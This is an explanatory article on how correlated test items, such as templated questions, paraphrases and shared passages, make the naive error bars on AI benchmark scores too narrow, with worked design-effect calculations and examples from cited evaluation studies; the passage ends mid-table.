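# Correlated test items and overstated confidence in AI evaluations

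## What the error bar on a benchmark score assumes

An AI benchmark is a set of test items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or harmful requests that a model should refuse, and a rule for scoring each answer. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has 164 items, and the mathematics benchmark MATH has 5,000. The benchmark score is nearly always the average of the item scores, so if each answer is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, it is the percentage of right answers. A different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different percentage, so careful evaluators publish an error bar with the score.

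The usual formula for the error bar on a benchmark score assumes that the items are unrelated to each other. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related items, such as one template filled with fifty sets of names and numbers, a dozen questions about one passage, or the same question in ten languages. A model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together. This makes the error bar too narrow, sometimes by a factor of three, so a gap between two models can look real when it could easily be due to chance.

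### The standard error and the 95% interval

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model gets 750 of them right, a score of 75%. The standard error of that score estimates how far it would typically move if someone drew a fresh 1,000 items from the same pool and ran the test again. Technically, it is the estimated standard deviation of the score over such repeats. For items marked right or wrong it depends on only two numbers, the score p and the item count n:

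standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.0137, or 1.4 percentage points.

The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Averaging n independent results divides that variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the same units as the score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here ±2.7 points, or 72.3% to 77.7%.

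The 95% describes the procedure rather than this particular interval. If a hundred teams each drew their own 1,000 items and built an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals should contain the model's true average over the whole pool. The proportion that actually do is called the coverage. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. This approximation is poor on small benchmarks. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer et al., 2025) found that with 100 items, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With 1,000 items and a score near 75%, that problem is slight. Dependence between items is a larger worry, and adding more items from the same sources does not fix it.

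### Independent draws from a larger population

The formula assumes that the questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen population, as Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Anthropic's plain-language companion, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population the "question universe" and describes the error bar as a way to separate a model's skill from chance in which questions were drawn. The draws must also be independent, meaning that, given the model's overall average, its result on one question doesn't help predict its result on another.

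Ten rewordings of one question are not independent. A word problem about sharing apples might be rewritten with pears, then with marbles, then with its sentences in another order. A model that fails the first three versions will probably fail the fourth. Counting each version as a separate result is like tossing a coin once and writing the result down ten times.

In the extreme case, the 1,000 items are 100 questions with ten rewordings each, and the model always gets the same result on all ten. Its 75% score is then an average of 100 separate results, so the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 points, and the 95% interval is ±8.5 points. The formula with n = 1,000 still gives a standard error of 1.4 points, because it uses only the score and the item count. Real rewordings fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and the design effect measures where. Miller reports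 results for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions on each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points under the naive formula and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far the example has assumed that the reader cares about the pool of possible items and not just the 1,000 in hand, which is a choice. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two options in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to them.

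Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. If a model's answers involve some randomness, it has a certain chance of getting each item right on any one run. Miller splits the variance of the score into the variance of these chances across items and the average run-to-run variance on the same item, both divided by n. The error bar for generalized accuracy is based on both parts, but the one for benchmark accuracy uses only the run-to-run part, since a repeat of the test would use the same items.

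Suppose that in the 1,000-item example the model always solves 700 items, never solves 200, and solves the remaining 100 half the time. Its expected score is 75%. The run-to-run variance averages 0.025 per item, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points and an interval of ±1.0 for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is still 1.4 points and the interval ±2.7. About 87% of the variance behind those figures comes from which items happened to be in the test, so rerunning the same items any number of times would remove at most the other 13%.

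Evaluators who confuse the two targets can report an interval that is too wide or too narrow. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied code benchmarks on which a model attempts each problem several times. According to Ye's (2026) summary of their result in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, counting every attempt as a separate item gives a pooled interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. It is too wide for the fixed set because the pooled formula includes the variance between problems, which should be left out when the problems are fixed. It is too narrow for new problems because the formula divides that variance by the number of attempts, when only adding problems can reduce it. Repeated attempts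 at a problem are themselves a group of items with a shared source. Zhou and colleagues advise evaluators to pilot with two or three runs, compute intervals by resampling whole problems, and spend the remaining budget on more problems unless the pilot shows that further runs are worthwhile.

In NIST's announcement of its report, *New Report* (2026), a comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, makes the practical difference visible. The ordinary formula gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy and valid ones for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. (The report's preferred method, a mixed model, narrows the generalized interval at the price of further assumptions.)

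The choice of items contributes more uncertainty on some tests than on others. When a test has an answer key, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the items. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributed about 80% of the total uncertainty to the choice of items and under 3% to prompt wording. On a safety benchmark where other language models graded the answers, the choice of grader contributed more uncertainty than the choice of items.

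### Whether a fixed list needs a correction

If the target is accuracy on the benchmark itself, the case against any correction for groups of items is strong. Ye, a statistician at the University of California, Irvine, argues that the spread in item difficulty is not sampling noise when the benchmark itself is of interest, as in reporting a score on a published list, comparing two models on it or auditing an item bank. Correlation between items from a shared source is then not sampling noise either. If a model cannot solve a problem, ten rewordings of it will all score zero on every run, so their agreement adds nothing to the variation between runs. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which gives recommendations for testing how well language models pick out relevant abstracts for a systematic review, holds that once every abstract in a review has both a true and a predicted label, "the concept of sampling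 error is meaningless".

Several prominent benchmarks follow this view in practice. Messing lists MLE-bench and PaperBench, which report only the variation between repeated runs, and OpenAI's system cards, which do much the same but state that the intervals may be too narrow. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, also treats its tasks as fixed. Its published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing's wider intervals separate none, but they account for the choice of both tasks and agent software, so the choice of tasks alone does not explain the whole change.

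The psychologist Herbert Clark made the classic objection in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a critique of how psychologists analyzed experiments on language. An experimenter might time people reading twenty nouns and twenty verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general. Testing more people would measure the difference between those forty words more precisely, but it would give very little information about the thousands of other nouns and verbs in the language. The difference could exist only because the twenty nouns happened to be easy ones. Similarly, running a model repeatedly on one benchmark measures its performance on those questions more precisely, but gives very little information about how it would perform on others.

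Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often tests would find an effect that did not exist. Tests that allowed for variation only between readers, or only between items, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when items differed little, which made them more likely to miss real effects.

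Clark's argument applies only when people make claims beyond the list of items tested. In AI they mostly do. Messing writes that "almost all evaluation claims aim to generalize", which seems right, because people buy models for work other than answering GPQA-Diamond questions. An exception is a team that only wants to sort the abstracts for one review and has labels for all of them. It makes no claim about a wider population, so it commits no fallacy.

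### How the items were sampled

Neither side of that argument settles which items belong in a group. Items can correlate because they share a template, a topic, an author or an answer format, and any of these could define the groups. The economists Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge considered the same question for data on people, whose earnings correlate within states but also within age groups. The usual advice was to use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow any correlation within a group, whenever they came out larger. They reject this advice in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022). They argue that the choice depends on how the units got into the sample and, in an experiment, how researchers assigned treatments to them, rather than on whether results correlate within groups. A benchmark has no real counterpart to assignment,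 because every model answers every item, so the choice for a benchmark score depends only on how the items were sampled.

Their simplest example is a researcher who estimates a population average from people picked at random, one by one, from the whole country. People in the same region resemble each other, but the ordinary standard error is still correct. Clustering the standard error by region makes the interval too wide, "possibly by a wide margin".

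In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half. They then drew a 1% random sample 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% interval covered the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was about seven times as large, and its interval covered the true effect every time, so it was far wider than necessary. If the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct and the ordinary one wrong. The sample would look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know from outside the data whether the population of interest contains clusters that the sample missed.

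A sample that includes a large share of all the clusters falls between these cases. The clustered error is then too large, because the part of the variance that comes from missing clusters should be multiplied by the fraction of clusters left out.

### A templated benchmark as the test case

Suppose the 1,000 items now come from 100 templates, each filled in ten ways, and the model again scores 75%. If the claim is that the model gets about 75% on these 1,000 items, the fixed-list position is right, and the error bar should include only run-to-run variation.

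Templates also let evaluators generate fresh names and numbers for every test, which makes memorized answers less useful. The items then change from test to test while the templates stay the same. By the reasoning of Abadie and co-authors, the error bar does not need to be widened in this case, because the sample includes every template in the population of interest. The naive ±2.7 is somewhat too wide, since each template supplies exactly ten items every time and differences in difficulty between templates therefore cannot change the score from one test to the next.

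Most readers will take the 75% as a statement about school mathematics. On that reading, the population contains groups of questions that the sample does not, because another team with the same brief would have written other templates. Clark's objection therefore applies in full, and the sampling argument leads to the same conclusion. The interval has to reflect a sample of 100 templates, however many fillings each one has.

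GSM-Symbolic comes close to this textbook case. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each, for 5,000 items in all. The source questions are therefore just over 1% of an actual population. The study found that models did worse on the variants than on the originals and took this as a sign that they could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites Clark's fallacy and re-runs 20 of the models, using an analysis that gives each template its own difficulty and resamples whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. Grouping does not explain all of this, because a comparison based on 100 original questions is weak under any method, but it does mean that the 5,000 variants supported the original finding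 less than their number suggested.

Clark's followers and the economists would disagree about a different benchmark, one with 1,000 questions drawn individually and at random from a bank of 100,000. Questions on optics would still correlate with each other, but clustering by topic would widen the interval unnecessarily, at least for a claim about the bank. The sampling argument gives better guidance here, and an evaluator who follows it should group items by the unit the benchmark's developers chose, such as the template, passage or seed question.

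Benchmark authors seldom draw their sources at random. They write templates that occur to them or pick passages that look suitable. The population behind generalized accuracy is therefore an assumption, as Miller acknowledges by calling it "hypothetical". An interval based on it accounts for chance variation in which templates the authors wrote, but not for a tendency to write easy ones. For a claim about generalized accuracy, then, an interval that accounts for groups is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

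## How correlation within groups widens the error: the design effect

An interval for generalized accuracy on the templated benchmark has to reflect a sample of 100 templates. The ten fillings of each template still provide more information than one would, because a model that solves one version of a word problem may fail the next. How much more depends on how strongly results within a template are correlated.

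Survey statisticians met this problem in household interviews. Sending interviewers to homes scattered across a country costs too much, so survey organizations pick a sample of villages or city blocks and visit several homes in each. Neighbors tend to resemble each other, so twenty homes in one village give less information about the country than twenty homes in twenty villages. Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) called the resulting change in precision the design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance it would have if the same number of units had been drawn independently.

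### From covariances to the design effect

The result on a single item has variance σ², which is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 at a score of 75%. The covariance of two results measures how much they vary together, and it is zero if the items are independent. For two items from the same template, it is ρσ², where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between results on two items in the same group. At ρ = 0, one result gives no information about the other, and at ρ = 1, the two always agree.

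Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the running example. If the model has solved one filling of a template, it has an 82.5% chance of solving another, compared with 52.5% if it failed the first. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) equivalently defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The total variance here is 0.1875, and 30% of that is 0.056, so the model's success rate varies from template to template with a standard deviation of about 24 points.

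The variance of a total is the sum of every item's variance and the covariances of all pairs of items, with each pair counted twice. The variances of the 1,000 items are σ² each and add up to 1,000σ². Each item shares its template with nine others, which gives 9,000 covariances of 0.3σ², or 2,700σ². The other 990,000 covariances are between items from different templates and are zero. The number of right answers therefore has a variance of 3,700σ², compared with 1,000σ² for independent items.

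The score is that number divided by 1,000, so its variance is 3,700σ² divided by 1,000². In general, for n items in groups of m:

variance of the score = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance from the naive formula. The second factor is the design effect, here 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Dividing the item count by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. Here it is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The standard error is therefore √(0.1875/270), or 2.6 points, and the 95% interval is ±5.2 points instead of ±2.7.

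The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0, so the naive formula is right. It rises to m when ρ = 1, as in the earlier case where all ten rewordings always get the same result and the interval is ±8.5 points. Repeated runs of one item can come close to that extreme. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 225 short scenarios about cultural values, running most models 30 times per scenario at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the answers. Counting every run as an independent result would have raised n from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

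### How often the naive interval misses

Converting a design effect of 3.7 into coverage makes its size easier to grasp. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Φ(1.96) is 0.975, so 2.5% of draws fall above 1.96 and, by symmetry, 2.5% fall below −1.96. The remaining 95%, which equals 2Φ(1.96) − 1, fall between the two.

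The naive interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors to each side of the score. The true standard error is larger by a factor of √deff, where deff is the design effect, so the same interval extends only 1.96/√deff true standard errors. Its coverage is therefore

true coverage = 2Φ(1.96/√deff) − 1.

For the running example, 1.96/√3.7 is 1.02 and Φ(1.02) is 0.846, so the coverage is about 69%. Suppose a hundred teams each write their own 100 templates and test a model whose generalized accuracy is exactly 75%. In a test at the 5% significance level, about five teams would conclude that the accuracy differs from 75% if they all used a correct standard error, and about 31 would if they all used the naive one. The same formula applies when comparing two models on the same items, but ρ is then the correlation among the item-by-item differences between the models, which may be more or less correlated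 than the scores.

The table gives the design effect for several group sizes and values of ρ, followed by the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval.

| Items per group (m) | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 (94%) | 1.10 (94%) | 1.30 (91%) | 1.50 (89%) |
| 5 | 1.20 (93%) | 1.40 (90%) | 2.20 (81%) | 3.00 (74%) |
| 10 | 1.45 (90%) | 1.90 (84%) | 3.70 (69%) | 5.50 (60%) |
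| 50 | 3.45 (71%) | 5.90 (58%) | 15.7 (38%) | 25.5 (30%) |

Even a weak correlation widens the error a lot when groups are large, because the number of correlated pairs grows with the square of the group size. A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice in a table of results, but in groups of 50 it cuts coverage to 71%, whereas even a strong correlation has little effect in groups of two. Kaur (2026) makes a similar calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for harmful test prompts written from templates. At ρ = 0.1, groups of 25 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

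Anglin's simulations closely match the coverage formula. They concern a language model that classifies several texts by each person. The simulated population had 2,000 people, and the classifier's accuracy varied from person to person around an average of 90%, which made ρ about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each and computed intervals as if all the texts were independent. These intervals contained the true accuracy about 65% of the time, and the formula gives 66%. With about three texts per person, intervals computed by resampling single texts contained the true accuracy about 92% of the time, which matches the formula.

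### The limit on what more items can do

The usual remedy for a wide interval is more data. On a templated benchmark, more data usually means more fillings, because a program can produce them at almost no cost. With C groups of m items each, the effective sample size is

Cm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] = C/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks toward zero, so the effective size approaches but never exceeds C/ρ. With 100 templates and ρ = 0.3, that limit is 333. Ten fillings per template give an effective size of 270. Fifty per template, as in GSM-Symbolic, would give 318 at the same ρ, so the 4,000 extra items would add only as much information as 48 independent ones.

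The ceiling exists because additional fillings only improve the estimate of how hard each of the 100 templates is for the model. They give no information about other templates that could have been written. At ρ = 0.3, each template counts as at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent items.

Meanwhile, the naive interval keeps shrinking as fillings are added. With 1,000 fillings per template, the benchmark would have 100,000 items and a naive interval of ±0.3 points, while the correct interval would still be ±4.7. The naive interval would contain the true value about 9% of the time. An evaluator who responds to doubts about a result by generating more items from the same templates will therefore become more confident while learning little more about the true value.

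Adding new sources avoids this ceiling because it increases C. If the 1,000 items came from 200 templates with five fillings each, the effective size would be 455 and the interval ±4.0 points. Anglin gives a similar comparison for 400 texts, an accuracy of 90% and ρ = 0.1. The 95% interval is ±4.3 points with ten texts per person and ±9.3 with fifty. The design effect alone would widen the second interval only to about ±7.1. Most of the remaining increase comes from an extra allowance for having only eight people in the sample.

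### Groups of unequal size

Few benchmarks have groups of exactly equal size. One passage may come with three questions and another with forty. The derivation hardly changes. A group of size m contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different items, so adding these up over all groups and dividing by n gives

design effect = 1 + ρ(Σm²/n − 1),

where Σm² is the sum of the squared group sizes. The quantity Σm²/n replaces the group size in the simpler formula. It is the average group size from the point of view of an item, since an item picked at random is more likely to come from a large group. Kalton and colleagues work through an example with five villages in which 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households take part, and ρ = 0.05. The ordinary average is 20 households, which gives a design effect of 1.95. The correct weighted average is 26, which gives 2.25. They consider the ordinary average good enough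 when group sizes vary little.

Benchmarks can be much more uneven than that. Suppose the 1,000 items come from 100 templates, but 90 templates have five fillings each and the other ten have 55 each. The average is still ten per template, so the equal-group formula still gives a design effect of 3.7. The correct value is 10.5, which reduces the effective sample size to 96 and widens the interval to ±8.7 points. The ten large templates supply 55% of the items but 94% of the correlated pairs, so they cause nearly all of the added variance. The score depends largely on the difficulty of these ten templates, which are a small sample.

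The effective size in this example is below 100, so the evaluator would have done slightly better with one filling of each template. Averaging within each template and then across templates would raise the effective size to about 234. But that average gives every template equal weight, so it estimates a different quantity if the large templates are systematically easier or harder than the small ones.

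Unequal weights also widen the error. A benchmark that averages its subject scores, for example, gives more weight to each item in a small subject. Kish proposed multiplying the design effect for groups by a second factor, nΣw²/(Σw)², where w is the weight of an item. He arrived at the combined formula largely by intuition and warned that his treatment might be incomplete. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, later derived it from the same variances and covariances used above. They showed that when groups are equal in size, the formula never understates the true design effect.

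### Where the formula is only approximate

The derivation assumes that all items are equally variable, that ρ is the same in every group and that items in different groups are uncorrelated. Differences in ρ between groups matter little when the groups are the same size, because only the average covariance enters the sum, but they matter more when sizes differ. Kalton and colleagues note that in household surveys ρ is often lower in larger areas, which tend to be more diverse. If large templates likewise produce more varied items, using a single ρ for all groups overstates the design effect.

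The assumption of no correlation between groups is more fragile. In the running example it sets 990,000 covariances to zero. If one author wrote all the templates and questions from different templates have a correlation of only 0.001, these pairs add 990σ² to the total, and the design effect rises from 3.7 to 4.7. Nobody could detect a correlation that small by looking at a few pairs of templates. Whether it belongs in the error bar depends on whether the claim covers questions by other authors. If it does, the correlation belongs there, and the template is too small a unit for the groups.

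The formula also assumes that the sample was drawn by group, not item by item. In one version of the simulation, Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, regardless of author. Texts by the same person were still correlated, yet the unadjusted intervals had about the right coverage. This agrees with Abadie and colleagues' argument that correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to adjust for it.

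Each estimate has its own design effect. Kalton and colleagues write that in a household survey, ρ is near zero for age and sex and often 0.03 to 0.05 for other variables, but it can be very high for access to a clinic in the village, because either everyone there has it or no one does. On a benchmark, ρ can differ between models even when the items are the same. It would be wrong to apply the design effect for one model's score to another model's score, or to the gap between two models, without checking.

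The design effect for part of a benchmark can also differ from the one for the overall score. Suppose the evaluator of the templated benchmark also reports accuracy on 200 especially hard items. If each of the 100 templates supplies two of them, the group size within this subset is two, and at ρ = 0.3 the design effect falls to 1.3, giving an effective size of 154. If the 200 items are all the fillings of 20 hard templates, the design effect stays at 3.7 and the effective size is 54. In a large study of survey data, Kish and Frankel found that the increase in variance was smaller for subgroup averages than for overall ones but did not disappear.

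An effective sample size reproduces the variance of the score, but it is not a real count of items. An evaluator can safely use it to build an interval around a score like 75%. Kaur warns against using it in formulas that need the whole distribution of results, such as the exact probability of seeing no failures, and recommends modeling the correlated results directly instead.

A negative ρ would mean that success on one item makes failure on others in its group more likely. The design effect is then below 1 and the naive interval is too wide. This can happen when test designers balance each group on purpose. If every passage came with five questions that a model could answer and five that it could not, every passage would yield the same score and the choice of passages would add no uncertainty. ρ would then be −1/9, the lowest possible value for groups of ten, because anything lower would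 make the variance negative. Survey designers get a milder benefit when they divide a population into strata and sample each one separately, which according to Kish and Frankel induces negative correlations. Kalton and colleagues consider a truly negative ρ unlikely within natural groups such as villages. But small samples often give negative estimates by chance, so a negative estimate on a benchmark is usually better read as a ρ close to zero than as evidence of extra precision.

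### The same mistake in other fields

Researchers in several other fields have treated related observations as independent. In economics, the problem arose when researchers merged data on people with data on the places where those people lived. For example, a regression might relate the wages of thousands of workers to their state's unemployment rate. All workers in a state share the same unemployment rate, and other local conditions affect all their wages, so the number of states limits the evidence much more than the number of workers does. Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, used such a regression to show that ignoring the groups can make standard errors far too small, so that variables with no effect appear significant.

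Even very weak correlations can have a large effect when groups are large. With 400 workers per state, a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 5. Cheah (2009), in *Clustering Standard Errors or Modeling Multilevel Data?*, connected Moulton's correction to the survey formula. In Cheah's simulations, standard errors corrected for clustering still led to more false findings than multilevel models, which explicitly estimate the variation between groups.

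Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). Hurlbert imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates one meter and ten meters below the surface of a lake. The researcher fills sixteen net bags with leaves and puts eight together at a single spot at each depth. The eight bags at each spot are repeated measurements of that one place. A statistical test may well find a significant difference between the two spots, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

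A design effect cannot correct the error in this experiment, because with one spot per depth the data contain no information about how much spots vary. A benchmark that compared algebra with geometry using one template for each would have the same flaw, however many ways it filled them in.

Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them. Many of the studies used no statistical tests, so they could not contain this error. The rate was 48% among the studies that did use tests, which numbered 101 according to *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996).

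Educational testing offers the closest parallel to AI benchmarks. Test developers call a set of questions about one passage a testlet. They judge a test partly by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers instead of chance. The usual formulas estimate reliability from how consistently people do across questions. But a student who happens to know about volcanoes may do well on all the questions about a volcano passage. The formulas count this consistency as evidence of general reading ability, although the student might have done poorly on a passage about another subject. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) examined two reading tests of four testlets each and found that the traditional reliability figures were "substantial overestimates".

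DROP has the same structure. The two standard errors Miller reported for it correspond to a design effect of about 9, so roughly nine of its questions gave as much information about the models' scores as one independent question would.

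## Templates, paraphrases, translations and shared passages

Items made from one template require the same reasoning but contain different names or numbers. Paraphrases and translations change a question's wording but keep its meaning and answer. Questions about one passage, as in DROP, require different information from the same text. When an evaluator runs one item several times, the results differ only because of randomness in the model's output.

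Results are more correlated when the items share more of what decides success. But ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups, so it also depends on how much the sources differ. If a benchmark mixes problems the model finds trivial with problems it has almost no chance of solving, rewording a problem will rarely change the result, and ρ will be close to 1. If the model has about an even chance on every problem, the same rewordings could decide many of the results, and ρ could be near zero. The ρ measured on one benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to the ρ of another benchmark built in the same way.

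### A benchmark built from 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of correlation in a templated benchmark for industrial maintenance. The benchmark is based on 118 rules that engineers wrote for monitoring boilers, chillers, air handling units and other equipment. Each rule lists the sensor readings that signal a fault and the inspections or repairs that might fix it.

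A program turned each rule into many multiple-choice questions. It split the rule into the combinations of conditions that could trigger it, so a rule of the form "(A or B) and C" became "A and C" and "B and C". It then paired each combination with a correct action and with wrong actions from dissimilar rules, and worded the question in one of ten ways. This produced 6,690 questions. In 5,180 of them the model has to pick the most relevant action, and in the rest, the action that does not belong.

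Questions from the same rule share a description of the equipment, many of the sensor conditions and a short list of correct actions. They differ in the exact combination of conditions, the wrong options and the phrasing. A model that knows what a certain pattern of readings means for a chiller can answer most of these questions.

The analysis of correlation covers only the 5,180 selection questions, so it uses a group size of about 45 rather than the 57 that 6,690 questions would give. If a model had an independent 75% chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy would vary across rules with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The observed standard deviation averaged 22 points across the models tested. De Silva and colleagues report a ρ of 0.87 to 0.91, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. With these figures, the 95% interval for a score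 of 75% is ±7.5 points instead of ±1.2.

These figures appear to overstate the problem. If ρ were 0.9, a model would get nearly all or nearly none of a rule's questions right, and the standard deviation of accuracy between rules would be about 41 points. But on average 31% of rules had an accuracy between 40% and 60%, and the observed standard deviation was 22 points, which is a variance of 0.049. The variance of a single result is 0.1875 at a score of 75%, and somewhat more for the weaker models. Dividing the first variance by the second, after a small deduction for chance variation within each rule, gives a ρ of about 0.2 to 0.25.

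The discrepancy probably comes from the denominator. Dividing the variance between rules by the total variance of a rule's average over 44 answers gives about 0.9. The design effect formula instead uses the total variance of a single answer, which is much larger. The 0.9 describes how reliably 44 questions measure a model's accuracy on one rule, not how strongly two of those questions are correlated.

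With ρ between 0.2 and 0.25, the design effect is about 10 to 12 and the effective sample size is roughly 500. A second set of intervals in the paper supports this. They are calculated by treating a model's accuracy on each rule as one observation, which requires no estimate of ρ. They average ±4.1 points, 3.2 times as wide as the naive intervals, which implies a design effect of about 10 (the square of 3.2). Even if all questions from a rule always had the same result, 118 rules would give an interval of ±7.8 points, so ±7.5 would mean that the extra questions had contributed almost nothing. De Silva and colleagues call the ±7.5 figure a looser bound and use the rule-level intervals in their main results.

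The paper's conclusion about the leading models does not depend on ρ and still holds after the correction. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within one point of each other on the main score, which weights all types of equipment equally. A rule-by-rule comparison of the top two models gave a p-value of 0.51, and no pair among the four closest models differed significantly. An appendix ranks the models by Elo rating, the system used for chess players, and reports a "clean lead" for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the main text, the intervals around those ratings do not separate the models because they come from resampling single questions.

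The top two models did not differ significantly in a question-by-question test either (p = 0.15). The t statistic, which is the gap between the models divided by its standard error, was 1.43 with questions as the unit and 0.66 with rules. If the gap was about the same in both tests, the standard error was 2.2 times as large with rules, which implies a design effect of roughly 4.7 for the gap. This is less than half the design effect for a single score, probably because rules that are hard for one leading model are also hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

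De Silva and colleagues suspect that models recognize the general shape of a rule without evaluating the conditions in each question. To test this, they reversed the comparisons in the questions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time, which is good evidence for their suspicion. The large spread between rules is weaker evidence, because a model that carefully evaluated every condition would still do badly on all the questions about equipment it knew little about. Their comparison with chance assumes that all rules are equally hard, so it can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. The error bar is the same under either explanation, because the sample is still 118 rules.

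### Templated tests of safety and bias

The template may matter even more in the tests of harmful behavior that Kaur discusses than in maintenance questions. If a template puts harmful requests inside a fictional story, and the story gets the model to comply with one request, it will probably work for many others.

Tests of social bias often keep a situation the same and swap the people in it. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) put nine such benchmarks into a common format. One of them, BBQ, tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a text does not contain the answer. In a toy example from the paper, a school needs a math teacher and the model has to choose between Mary and James. The researchers asked each question of this kind with the options in both orders, because models tend to favor an option because of its position. They collected 25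 answers to every prompt, so one situation produced 50 answers.

Swapping the order can make the correlation positive or negative, depending on the model. Suppose the score is the share of answers that favor James. A model that always prefers James chooses him in both orders, so the two results agree and ρ is close to 1. A model that always picks the first option chooses James in one order and Mary in the other, so its two results are always opposite, ρ is −1, and the situation adds no noise to the score. Evaluators who use both orders deliberately balance each group, which is one of the few cases where a negative ρ is believable. But ρ is negative only for models that follow position, so a single correction for all models would be wrong for some of them.

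How a model is run can also change the correlation. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that when models had to choose between two groups of people, step-by-step reasoning made their preferences more stable across rewordings of the prompt. More stable preferences generally mean a higher ρ among those rewordings. If an evaluator estimates ρ with reasoning off, the published intervals could therefore be too narrow for the same model with reasoning on.

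### Paraphrases

If a model understands a question, rewording it should not change the result, so ρ within a family of paraphrases should be close to 1, but measured values are lower. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 language models on rewordings of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. The models answered with random sampling turned off, so any disagreement within a family came from the wording.

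For each question, the researchers calculated the probability d that two randomly picked wordings had different results, and averaged it over all questions. This can be converted into ρ. Two results from unrelated questions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Correlation reduces that probability by the factor 1 − ρ, so

ρ = 1 − d/[2p(1 − p)].

The table shows the results of this formula for four of the models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a selection of 500 problems from MATH). Accuracy is the average over all wordings.

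| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | d | ρ | MATH-500: accuracy | d | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 58.3% | 0.23 | 0.53 | 55.4% | 0.13 | 0.74 |
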